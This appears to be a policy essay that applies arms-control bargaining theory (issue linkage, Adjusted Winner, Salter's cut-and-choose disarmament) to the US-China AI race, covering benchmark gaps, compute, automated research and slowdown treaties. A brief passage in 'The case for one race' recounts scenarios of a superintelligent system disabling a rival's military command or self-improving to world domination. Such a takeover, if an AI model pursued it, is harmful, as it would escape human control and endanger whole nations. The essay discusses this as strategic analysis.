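The London Treaty of 1930 fits this pattern. Its rate for trading large cruisers against small ones fell between Admiral Jones's valuation and MacDonald's, so each side could count the trade as a gain. However, Jones's formula may have understated how much he valued large cruisers.

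### Adding issues to the talks

Negotiators have a zone of agreement if some deal would leave every party better off than no deal. Sebenius (1983) shows in *Negotiation arithmetic* that adding an issue can create or enlarge this zone. In the example, talks about warships alone would fail because A would lose by cutting its warships and get nothing in return, but adding submarines to the talks makes a deal possible.

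Sebenius also shows that an added issue can shrink or destroy the zone. If B refused to sign unless A gave up a border claim that A valued at 5, the gain of 0.8 would not be enough to persuade A.

Some historical evidence suggests that linking issues helps governments reach agreement. *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (Poast, 2012) compares successful and failed talks about European alliances between 1860 and 1945. It finds that offers to link an alliance to trade substantially raised the chance of agreement. However, those governments were looking for allies, and rivals have less reason to trust each other.

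Linkage can also make promises easier to keep. *Issue Linkage, Credible Delegation, and Policy Cooperation* (Spagnolo, 2001) models two countries that repeatedly face several temptations to cheat. Suppose a country would gain 10 by cheating on warships but lose 25 in future cooperation, and would gain 20 by cheating on submarines but lose 12. A warship treaty would hold on its own, but a submarine treaty would not. If any breach ended both treaties, a country that cheated on both would gain 30 but lose 37, so both treaties would hold.

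A willingness to trade can also help a government prove that its fears are real, which France could not do in 1932. *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2010) models a state that tells its rival which of two issues it would fight over. The state values getting its way on both issues at 50 and war at 20. Losing an issue lowers its payoff by 35 if it cares about the issue and by 5 if it doesn't.

In Trager's example, a state that cares about only one issue can say so, win that issue and end up with 45. If it claimed to care about both, its rival would concede both 64 per cent of the time and otherwise concede neither, leading to war. The state would then average only 39.2, so it does better to be honest. A state that cares about neither issue still does best by bluffing that it cares about both. But when a state admits that one issue matters less, its rival can believe both the admission and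 the state's claim about the other issue. By this reasoning, A's offer to give up warships would make its complaint about submarines more believable. Trager also cites the political scientist James Morrow's objection that a government that tries to link issues may look weak.

### Dividing by points

Steven Brams and Alan Taylor devised a procedure called Adjusted Winner for finding trades of this kind. Each party secretly divides 100 points among the items in dispute. NYU's *Adjusted Winner* illustrates it with a divorce:

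| Item | Bob's points | Carol's points |
|---|---|---|
| Retirement account | 40 | 50 |
| Home | 30 | 20 |
| Summer cottage | 10 | 15 |
| Investments | 10 | 10 |
| Other | 10 | 5 |

Each item first goes to whoever gave it more points. Bob is behind, so he also gets the investments, on which they tied. Carol then has 65 points and Bob has 50. To even this out, Carol gives Bob part of the retirement account, because it is the item on which her points exceed his by the smallest ratio. If Bob gets a share p of it, their totals are equal when 50 + 40p = 65 − 50p, so p is 1/6. Each ends up with 56.7 points, more than half by their own valuation.

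For the two fleets, the items could be a cut in A's warships and a cut in B's submarines. If each government gives 70 points to the cut it wants from the other, each gets that cut and scores 70.

Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues (2015), in *The Adjusted Winner Procedure*, note that the procedure's guarantees assume truthful valuations. If both parties are honest, neither prefers the other's share, and no other division would be better for both. But if Bob knows Carol's points, he could lower his claim on the home from 30 to 21 and raise his claim on the retirement account from 40 to 49. He would still get the home, and his share of the account would rise from 17 to 24 per cent. By their true values, Bob would then have 59.7 points and Carol 52.9. Rival governments spend heavily on learning what each other values, so they might be able to misstate their priorities in the same way.

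### Salter's proposal

In the 1980s Stephen Salter, an engineer at the University of Edinburgh, proposed a way for the superpowers to disarm without agreeing on what any weapon was worth. It adapts the rule by which one child cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece. O'Neill (1990), in *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War*, traces the idea to an earlier proposal by Kuhn. *A bargaining model for disarmament negotiations* (1963) had already applied it to disarmament, as a way to avoid haggling over thousands of classes of weapons. Spencer (1985), in *New Proposal Would Cut Through Arms Asymmetries*, describes how Salter's version would work:

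1. Each side lists its nuclear weapons and gives each one a percentage of the arsenal's military value, so that the list adds up to 100.
2. The two sides agree on the size of a cut, such as 1 per cent.
3. Each side picks weapons from the other's list up to that percentage, and the owner dismantles them.
4. Each side revalues what it has left, and they begin another round.

If A values its own ships by its usual weights, each warship is 5.2 per cent of its fleet and each submarine is 12.1 per cent. For a 10 per cent cut, B can remove 1.9 warships or 0.8 submarines from A's fleet, counting fractions of a ship. B fears warships more, so it removes warships. A submarine is 4.8 per cent of B's list, so A removes 2.1 of them. A gains 0.89 and B gains 0.72, each by its own weights.

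This works because each side loses exactly 10 per cent of its strength by its own valuation, whatever the other picks. The selections average 10 per cent of the threat the picking side sees, so it can always choose one that removes at least that much. It can do better unless it values the weapons exactly as their owner does. Each side therefore expects its strength relative to its rival's to stay the same or improve, but the stronger side's absolute lead can still shrink. If both sides agree that one has 100 units of strength and the other 50, a 10 per cent cut reduces the lead from 50 to 45, and the stronger side may object.

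Salter expected the two sides to value the same weapons differently. Missiles suited to a surprise attack greatly frighten the other side, but they are less valuable to their owner because they are vulnerable. Submarine missiles reassure their owner more because they can survive an attack and retaliate. The scheme should therefore remove the most threatening weapons first.

Theory gives some support for disarming in small steps. Deng and Conitzer (2018), in *Disarmament Games with Resources*, give an example in which two players each have weapons x and y. Using x raises a player's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other's by 2. Using y only lowers the other's payoff by 2. Without disarmament, both use x and each ends up with −1. If one player scraps both weapons first, the other can keep x and gain 1. But if the first player scraps only x, it can still threaten to use y. The second player then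 does best to scrap both of its weapons, after which the first can scrap y.

Finding such a sequence can be computationally very hard when players can scrap only whole weapons. Deng and Conitzer prove that players who can cut by fractions can reach any desirable outcome. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) finds that it is similarly hard to decide whether any promise by players not to use certain actions is sure to leave nobody worse off.

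### Lies, combinations and hidden weapons

Governments could try to cheat Salter's scheme by misstating what their weapons are worth. If A expects B to choose warships, it could declare each warship to be worth 8.5 per cent of its fleet instead of 5.2. B's 10 per cent would then remove only 1.2 warships. But B would still remove 10 per cent of the threat as it judges it, so A's lie would only take away B's gain beyond that 10 per cent.

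Exaggeration is also risky. If A declares each warship to be worth 9 per cent, its four submarines must share the remaining 10 per cent. B would then do better to take all four submarines, which are nearly half of A's fleet by A's true weights. A gains from lying only if it knows quite accurately what B fears.

The Christian Science Monitor's *A fresh start* set out the reverse of Salter's plan in March 1984. Each superpower would divide 1,000 points among the other's weapons according to how threatening they were, and the owner would choose which to scrap. If B valued A's ships honestly, A would give up 1.2 warships for a 10 per cent cut, the same number as if it lied perfectly under Salter's plan. B could lie by giving warships fewer points, which would make A scrap up to 1.9. When everyone is honest, the choice of plan determines who gets the extra gain.

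Combinations of weapons are a more serious problem. O'Neill asks what assumptions about how weapons interact would allow a process that nobody could complain about. Suppose a country has 20 missile batteries and 2 radars, and each radar can guide 10 batteries. Losing a radar disables half the force, and losing a battery removes 5 per cent of it. The two radars are therefore worth 100 per cent and the batteries another 100, so an accurate list of values adds up to 200 per cent rather than 100. If the owner halves every value, a battery counts as 2.5 per cent. A rival with a 10 per cent allowance can then remove four batteries, which is 20 per cent of the force.

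*A New Approach to Arms Control*, Kissinger's 1983 essay in Time, warns that when each missile carries many warheads, deep cuts can leave fewer targets for a surprise attack and make its result easier to predict. Equal percentage cuts can also leave a side with too few warheads to retaliate. In the earlier example, a 60 per cent cut would leave B with 192 warheads after an attack, just short of the 200 it needed, even if the same share survived.

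Peter Lewis, who extended Salter's scheme to many countries, suggested excluding minimum forces from the bargaining. With 100 countries, each would divide its forces into 10,000 packages and lose one to each of the other 99, a cut of about 1 per cent. Lewis also pointed out that military factions would argue over values within their own country, where the president could settle the matter.

Hidden weapons matter little at first but much more as declared stocks shrink. Suppose two countries each have 100 units and one hides 20 of them. When declared stocks have fallen by half, the cheating country has 60 units and its rival has 50. When they have fallen by nine-tenths, it has 28 and its rival has 10. At 1 per cent a round, getting that far would take about 230 rounds. Salter intended the slow pace to allow time for inspections, and either side could stop if it suspected cheating. But a false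 suspicion could also end the process.

### When a linked deal fails

When issues are linked, a dispute over one can block agreement on the others. In the mid-1980s the Soviet Union offered to cut nuclear weapons by half while opposing the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Ronald Reagan's missile defence programme. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Talks* argued that one aim of the offer was to make the United States give up SDI. After the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, Dissent's *A Path to Disarmament* noted that even a tentative agreement on cuts depended on settling SDI. In February 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev separated medium-range missiles from that dispute, and in December the two countries signed a treaty eliminating them.

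The threat to end every deal after any breach strengthens a linked agreement, but it also means that a small violation or a mistaken accusation can end cooperation that was working. *Linkage Politics* describes how such a collapse can cross between domestic and foreign affairs, as when a broken bargain at home triggers a breakdown abroad.

Governments may also build weapons to have something to trade. In 1981 the Federation of American Scientists complained that the Carter administration had committed to the MX, a large new missile, to improve the prospects of the SALT II arms control treaty. A programme that starts as a bargaining chip gains supporters and may continue after the deal is made.

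A fair trade can become a bad one when technology changes. Suppose B's submarines become easier to find and A raises its weight on warships from 0.3 to 0.6. A deal in which A scraps two warships and B scraps two submarines, which had gained A 0.8, would now leave A worse off by 0.4. In an essay in Time, Kissinger described a similar risk in Reagan's 1982 proposal for nuclear cuts. He estimated that the proposal would have reduced the American missile submarine force from the 42 boats permitted under SALT to 15 or fewer, with at most ten at sea at once. An advance in hunting submarines would then have been much more dangerous.

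New dimensions can also appear after a treaty is signed. The 1972 limit on launchers, for example, did not cover multiple warheads. Chalmers (1991), in *Reciprocal Disarmament*, reports the critics' view that no treaty can cover and quantify every important part of military strength. Salter proposed that a side could add a new missile if it declared the missile's value and let its rival remove weapons of the same value. This would work for a missile that both sides recognised as a weapon, but not for a civilian technology that later turned out to have military uses.

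### When does disagreement help?

Disagreement about weights helps when each government can judge a deal by its own values, but it gets in the way when the treaty requires them to agree on who is ahead or what each weapon is worth. The governments whose fleets appear in the table can reach (6, 4) without agreeing on the value of a submarine. If they first had to agree on an index, A would want submarines to count heavily, B would want warships to count heavily, and they might never start cutting.

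Each side must also have enough of what the other fears. If A and B swapped weights, each would care most about the type of ship it had more of. Both would then lose if A scrapped warships in return for B scrapping submarines. Both could gain if A scrapped submarines and B scrapped warships, but A has only four submarines.

Even when both sides would gain from a deal, each has a reason to hide how much. If B learns that A would accept as little as 0.43 submarines for each warship, B can offer barely more than that. A may therefore pretend to value its warships more highly than it does. If both sides exaggerate enough, they will miss a deal that would have helped them.

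Finally, a government must be willing to trail on one axis in return for a lead on another. If neither government will trail on any axis, they can trade down to (6, 4), but they cannot go on to (4, 4) and (6, 2), where each would be ahead by its own weights.

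## Is the competition over AI one race or several?

A government can accept trailing in one dimension of a technology race if leading in that dimension does not determine who leads in the others. In artificial intelligence (AI), the United States and China each lead in some dimensions, and analysts disagree about whether one of those dimensions will determine who leads in the rest.

### The case for one race

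In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race". Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, quote its main argument that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. The plan compares the competition over AI to the space race, which had a finish line because the United States chose one.

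The economic version of the argument does not depend on a finish line. A country that builds its offices and factories around one supplier's chips and software may find it costly to switch, so an early lead could last. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said the United States would be winning if 80 per cent of the world used American AI technology. Market share is easy to measure, but it can fall again, so reaching 80 per cent would not end the race.

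The more serious argument is that once AI can do AI research, each system can help build the next, and a small lead might grow until nobody could catch up. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the result a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technology sufficient for complete world domination. Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes a letter in which the writer Dan Wang describes two routes to it. A superintelligent system might use cyberattacks to disable a rival's military command, or improve itself so fast that its owner gained a scientific lead nobody could overcome.

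The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. All the contributors expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown.

If this is right, trailing in robots or electricity matters little, because the winner's AI would soon make up the difference. At a party in San Francisco, someone told Wang not to worry about the future of manufacturing because AI would solve it.

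### The case for several

Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count five races between the United States and China:

| Race | Kahl and Mitre's assessment |
|---|---|
| Building the most capable AI | Narrow American lead, with China's best models months behind |
| Using AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies | American procurement is slow, and China can turn civilian technology to military use more easily |
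| Using AI throughout the economy | The United States excels in software, China in manufacturing and robots |
| Supplying AI to other countries | The United States concentrates on rich countries, while China is moving into poorer ones |
| The race to the bottom on safety | A race to avoid |

The race to the bottom is a shared danger, and leading it is no advantage. In the other four races, being first to build a powerful system is not enough, because the country that uses such systems best may gain more than the country that invents them. Kahl returned to the subject in January 2026 with *The Myth of the AI Race* in Foreign Affairs. According to its subtitle, neither country could "achieve true tech dominance".

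A government that believes in several races may be just as competitive as one that believes in a single race. Kahl and Mitre want Washington to do more in all four, with tax credits for industrial robots, faster military procurement and public finance for data centres abroad, alongside narrow cooperation with China on safety. A government that took all of this advice would come close to refusing to trail on any axis, which can be the most expensive policy.

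Arbel and Tokson also see no finish line, but conclude that the United States can regulate AI like other technologies. Their main reason is that AI knowledge spreads easily to competitors, so a leader that speeds up also speeds up its rivals. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and kept its methods secret. Competitors still learned from the release that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model, R1, four months later. Rivals can also train their models on the outputs of better ones, a practice called distillation. Anthropic, another American AI company, says three Chinese firms did this with more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

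Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades, because these leads depend on factories, capital and practical knowledge that a rival can't download. AI methods spread quickly, but AI runs on chips that few companies can make.

Even a decisive advantage would not end the race by itself. Arbel and Tokson point out that a superior weapon ends the race for good only if its owner conquers the rival, destroys the rival's ability to do AI research or forces it into permanent submission. Wang notes that the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb. Sam Roggeveen, who wrote the Lowy Institute's article, replies that coming first mattered a great deal during the Second World War and perhaps much less during the Cold War. Whether the AI race has a finish line therefore depends partly on what a government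 with a large lead would be willing to do.

### Who is ahead in 2026?

The best American and Chinese models are months apart, but estimates of how many months differ widely. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis to measure how far open-weight models, whose weights can be downloaded, trailed the leading model on 3 December 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese open-weight model on the index, had 337, a score an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had 323, a score first reached 177 days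 before. By this measure, China was about three months behind the United States on the best model of any kind and about three months ahead on the best open-weight model.

A developer's choice of tests can change how far behind it appears. DeepSeek's own results put its V4 Pro model about two months behind the American frontier in spring 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), ran its own tests and found a gap of about eight months. CAISI had committed to its nine tests before seeing the results, and two of them were not public, which makes it hard to train on their answers. Its estimate is therefore better evidence of general ability than DeepSeek's, although it still depends on CAISI's choice of five fields and equal weighting of them.

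By July the gap on CAISI's tests had narrowed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, released in June, was about as capable overall as an American model released the previous December.

Percentages can make the same gap look trivial. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index called the gap "effectively closed", with the top American model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 per cent. But a percentage depends on where the scale starts. Kimi's 337 points are 8 per cent below Claude's 368. If Artificial Analysis subtracted 300 from every score, the same gap would be 46 per cent. Measuring the gap in days avoids this problem, although the result depends on when companies choose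 to release their models.

The American lead is much larger in hardware. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Smuggling makes the Chinese figure uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000, or about a third of the country's total. If the estimate for the other two-thirds is right, the total could be anywhere from 1.6 million to 2.9 million. But even if China's share were twice the estimate, the American share would be more than three times China's, so the uncertainty leaves no doubt about who leads, unlike the uncertainty over the missile gap in 1960.

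The measures below use different methods and date from different times, so they are better evidence of who leads on each dimension than of which lead matters most.

| Dimension | Ahead | Size of the lead | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best public model | United States | 93 days | Raschka, December 2026 |
| Best public model | United States | about 6 months | CAISI, July 2026 |
| Best open-weight model | China | about 3 months | Raschka, December 2026 |
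| Installed AI computing power | United States | 72 per cent of the world total against about 10 | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
| AI chip production | United States | Huawei makes under 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia | Epoch AI, September 2026 |
| AI revenue | United States | China's six leading firms earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
| New electricity supply | China | about 430 gigawatts added in 2024 | Chinese official figures |
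| Industrial robots | China | installs more than any other country | Kahl and Mitre |
| Military adoption | Disputed | no agreed measure | Kahl and Mitre |

China added 430 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, a very large addition for one year and about a third of total American capacity. Arbel and Tokson overstate it when they write that China added more than the entire American grid has.

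The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China but leads by only a few months on models. Leaks partly explain why the lead is so small, and efficiency may explain more. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that American agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but analysts thought this was not the only explanation. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than the closest comparable American model on five of seven tests, ranging from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive.

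### Which gaps do the two sides complain about?

American politicians often warn that the United States could fall behind on AI, not that it already has. Arbel and Tokson quote Vice President JD Vance's fear that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Senator Ted Cruz used the race to argue against European-style regulation, and industry lobbyists used it to support a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said that falling behind on AI would mean falling behind everywhere. These arguments can be made whether or not the United States currently leads, as could forecasts of Soviet missiles in the 1950s.

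Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 gave Americans reason to worry about the present gap in AI. Two days later, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that the model had "all but erased" the American lead, citing tests of front-end coding, the part of programming that deals with what users see. Five days after that, British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network that required 32 steps, Kimi K3 completed 17 on average and the best American models completed 28.5. Both reports were accurate, but they relied on tests of different skills.

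American companies also choose which comparisons to make. In an essay on two possible outcomes by 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power but that Chinese laboratories are "not far behind" on model intelligence. It uses the lead in computing power to argue for keeping export controls on chips, and the smaller lead in intelligence to warn against complacency. Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories, so it has a commercial interest in the policy it recommends.

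Chinese executives tend to point to a shortage of computing power. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) describes them playing down hopes of overtaking the United States because of it. The government has responded by pooling the computing power it has. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes a national network, launched in 2022, that connects data centres across the country somewhat like an electricity grid. Meanwhile, *China Daily* celebrated how small the gap between Chinese and American models had become.

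The two governments may also have different goals. In a report from its research centre, JPMorganChase describes Washington as betting on the most advanced models and hardware, and Beijing as increasingly focused on using AI on a large scale. If so, each could reach its goal without the other losing. But a government may decide to compete in a field it had neglected if it sees its rival pull ahead there.

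### Do AI capabilities rise together?

If a model that is better at mathematics is usually also better at programming and biology, a single index can show who has the best AI. Otherwise, each country can keep finding a test on which it trails.

CAISI's method starts from the assumption that they rise together. It comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students who sit different exams. Each model i has one level of capability, θᵢ, and each task j has one level of difficulty, δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

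p = 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

If a model's capability, θ, equals a task's difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI converts θ into points, and each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. In May 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro had 800. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so if DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving a task, the formula gives GPT-5.5 a 93 per cent chance.

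CAISI chose this version because it is simple and predicts well. But the formula gives each model only one capability score, so if a model is excellent at mathematics and poor at cyberattacks, the formula averages the two into a middling score.

CAISI's scores from July allow a rough check of the assumption. They cover two Chinese models (GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), two from Anthropic (Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview) and GPT-5.5. All five have scores on five tests outside mathematics, although CAISI estimated one of the 25 from a partial run:

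| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges | 39 | 32 | 48 | 66 | 71 |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 42 | 44 | 61 | 80 | 78 |
| Fixing software faults | 75 | 74 | 87 | 90 | 81 |
| Science olympiad problems | 75 | 74 | 80 | 83 | 79 |
| Graduate science questions | 91 | 90 | 91 | 93 | 96 |

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation. Once the tests are put on a common scale, a single component accounts for about 81 per cent of the variation here, and both Chinese models score lower on it than all three American ones. A second component, which accounts for about 18 per cent, mainly separates Anthropic's models, which are relatively strong at fixing software, from OpenAI's model, which is relatively strong at hacking and graduate science. On this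 evidence, one index captures most of the difference between the two countries, and the largest remaining difference is between two American companies.

Five models are too few to settle the question, since even unrelated scores would produce a sizeable first component. The size of the common factor also depends on the sample. It will be large in a group that includes both strong and weak models, because the strong ones are better at nearly everything, whereas models that are close to each other differ mainly in their particular strengths. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are close overall, and across all nine of CAISI's tests, including mathematics, Mythos Preview leads on five and GPT-5.5 on four. As the best Chinese and American models get closer, a single index will therefore be less useful for judging which is ahead, and each side will find it easier to point to a test that it is losing.

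Counting wins is not a good way to measure how strongly different skills are correlated. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, counted results on 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published. Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, so no model led another on all 35. But even if the correlation between any two tests were 1/2, as in the earlier calculation, one of two evenly matched models would lead on all 35 only 1 time in 18.

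The sizes of the gaps are more informative. In mathematics, GLM-5.2 was within about 2 percentage points of the best American models on all three of CAISI's tests. On CAISI's private test of rewriting programs, it scored 42 per cent, against 80 per cent for Mythos Preview. But the mathematics tests are based on school competitions, and every model scored at least 95 per cent, so they were too easy to show which model is best. Harder tests might reveal a gap in mathematics as large as the one in programming.

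The best evidence that AI models' abilities are separate comes from tests of cyberattack skills. When asked to turn 41 software flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the most capable American models did so for an average of 20. Yet Kimi K3 ranked above Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests run by the AI evaluator Arena and cited by Axios. Distillation could explain the contrast, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests, since a model trained on another model's answers would learn most about the tasks its developers chose to copy.

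The contrast may not last. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports a British government finding that the gap between open and closed models in cyber capabilities shrank in 2026. GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in cyber, where it matched an American model four months older, than overall, where it matched one six months older.

However strongly these skills are correlated, a country can lead in one part of the competition and trail in another. The United States leads by about seven to one in computing power but trails in robots and new electricity supply. A common factor among models therefore supports the idea of one race to build the best AI, but it does not show that winning that race would decide the others.

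### Could automated research decide the rest?

AI that does research might connect these dimensions by strengthening a player in all of them, as infrastructure does in Kovenock and Roberson's theory. Better AI could design better chips, run factories more efficiently and write better military software. In a simple case, we can calculate how much this would widen a lead.

Suppose the leader is L months ahead when its AI begins to automate research, which makes its progress m times as fast. By the time the follower reaches the same point, L months later, the leader has made mL months' worth of ordinary progress. If L is 3 and m is 2, the lead grows from three months' worth to six. If m is 10, it grows to 30.

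But once the follower automates too, it also moves m times as fast, so it reaches each of the leader's earlier levels three months after the leader did. If both follow the same path, the follower stays three months behind even if progress keeps accelerating, though the gap in capability can become enormous.

A small lead therefore becomes decisive only in some circumstances. The leader might use the three months to stop the follower, such as by disabling its data centres. Or the follower might speed up less because it has fewer chips to run its automated researchers. If the leader progresses at four times the ordinary rate after automation and the follower at only twice, the lead equals 12 months of ordinary progress when the follower automates and 36 months a year later. Leaks shrink the lead, because the follower can copy part of the leader's progress without repeating the research.

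Arbel and Tokson answer the automation argument by pointing to diminishing returns, and expect competitors to catch up soon after their own systems start improving themselves. Equal rivals would stay the same length of time apart, but these rivals have very different amounts of computing power. Arbel and Tokson also predict that hardware, industry and electricity will be the final bottlenecks, and suggest that competitors may have the advantage there. That is plausible for electricity but not for chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output of computing power to fall to around 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. It estimates that even smuggling in ten times as much usable memory as China makes would raise the 2028 figure to only about 11 per cent.

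There is now evidence of a speed-up at one company. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. If the leading American models are all improving at that pace, a 93-day lead now represents as much progress as a lead of about six months did before.

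A second METR report that November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tracks the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. This length was doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, a model 93 days ahead can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as its rival. If doubling took twice as long, the same lead would mean tasks only 1.3 times as long.

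METR's findings suggest that the speed-up reaches many kinds of intellectual work. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation, and were improving on tasks that are hard to score. But most of the tasks involve software. METR did not measure whether chip factories, power stations or robot production were speeding up, and those depend on construction, equipment and materials as well as ideas. So far, investing in automated research seems to help in every field of software, but that is too narrow to support the single-race argument.

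The AI Futures Project's forecast adds less independent support than it might seem, because its main evidence is also an estimate that AI is speeding up one company's research.

### What would favour each view?

If automated research is making the American lead decisive, Chinese models should trail by more and more time, but so far they have not. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights became public, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November. The gap was 93 days in December, partly because a model is closest on the day of its release and K3.1 Pro's successor had not yet come out. Raschka warns that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private. If American companies use their best models internally for longer before selling them, the real gap could grow even while the gap between public models stays small.

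If the gap held steady at three to six months for several years, that would suggest that the race has no finish line, especially if governments' testers found the same gap with private tests and had access to unreleased models. If the gap on such tests grew past a year in every field at about the same time, that would suggest that automation creates a threshold. The case for a single race would be even stronger if the country with the best AI then caught up quickly in a physical field where it had trailed. For the United States, that would mean closing the gap in robots or new electricity supply much faster than its ordinary investment could explain.

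The threshold may be hard for a rival to see. When Apollo 11 landed, Soviet leaders knew the Americans had reached the finish line. But if an American or Chinese laboratory automated its research, the first sign visible to outsiders might be a series of better models, and the rival would have to guess whether they reflected ordinary progress or the start of a lead it could never close.

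## What could a slowdown agreement count?

Governments might want to slow AI down for three purposes, and a rule that achieves one can defeat another. They may want to limit absolute capability, so that nobody builds a system above some level of danger. They may want to limit the rate of growth, to give researchers and lawmakers more time to prepare for each advance. Or they may want to preserve relative positions, so that neither country loses its place by slowing down.

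Suppose the leader's best system scores 100 on some scale, the follower's scores 80, and both gain 40 points a year. The table shows where they would be two years after an agreement began. The time gap is how long ago the leader had the follower's current score.

| Rule | Leader | Follower | Gap in points | Gap in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 180 | 160 | 20 | 6 months |
| Freeze at present levels | 100 | 80 | 20 | 2.5 years and rising |
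| Common ceiling of 110 | 110 | 110 | 0 | None |
| Growth limit of 10 points a year | 120 | 100 | 20 | 2 years |

The common ceiling erases the lead. The growth limit leaves the gap at 20 points, but the follower then needs four times as long to reach the leader's current level. To stay only six months behind under that limit, the follower would first have to close 15 of those points.

If China and the United States both slowed to a quarter of their present speed and kept the same difference in capability, the 93-day delay that Raschka measured would grow to about a year. Chinese officials could then say the slowdown had quadrupled their delay, and American officials could say the capability gap had not changed.

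Some American proposals aim both to limit AI capability and to keep the United States ahead. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends both research on verifying AI development and tighter chip controls to extend the American lead. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes denying advanced chips to states without a certified regulator, while letting the United States and its allies train the most advanced models in a joint project. Both plans might slow other countries, but they give China little reason to take part.

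### What would a freeze lock in?

Both sides can object to a freeze, even though it seems neutral because it treats everyone alike. When neither is ahead on every measure, each can say that the freeze makes permanent the deficit it cares about, as Senator Jackson did about missile launchers in 1972.

A freeze on chips would lock in the large American lead in computing power. If the freeze also covered industry, it would preserve China's lead in robots. Chinese officials could object that a freeze on models alone would keep them three to six months behind the current frontier, and American officials could object that it would stop them from using their advantage in chips to build better models.

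A common ceiling addresses the complaint of whichever side is behind, as the equal limits on tanks did in the CFE treaty. The leader gives up its lead, so it needs some other reason to want the ceiling, such as fear of what either side might build next.

### Chips and training runs

Chips are the easiest thing for an agreement to count, because few companies can make them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, report that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. They think data centres with 100,000 AI chips would be easy to find, and those with 10,000 probably would be too. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect that clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult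 to find.

Scher and colleagues count chips in H100-equivalents. One unit is the speed of an Nvidia H100, which performs 990 trillion operations a second at a standard precision. Like the standard ton in the naval treaties, this unit leaves out some real differences. Memory also affects how well a chip trains AI, but they think speed matters more.

A limit on chips bounds how much computing a country can do, whether for training models, running them or experimenting with new methods. It does not bound what developers achieve with each operation. In simplified form:

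effective computing power = C × A

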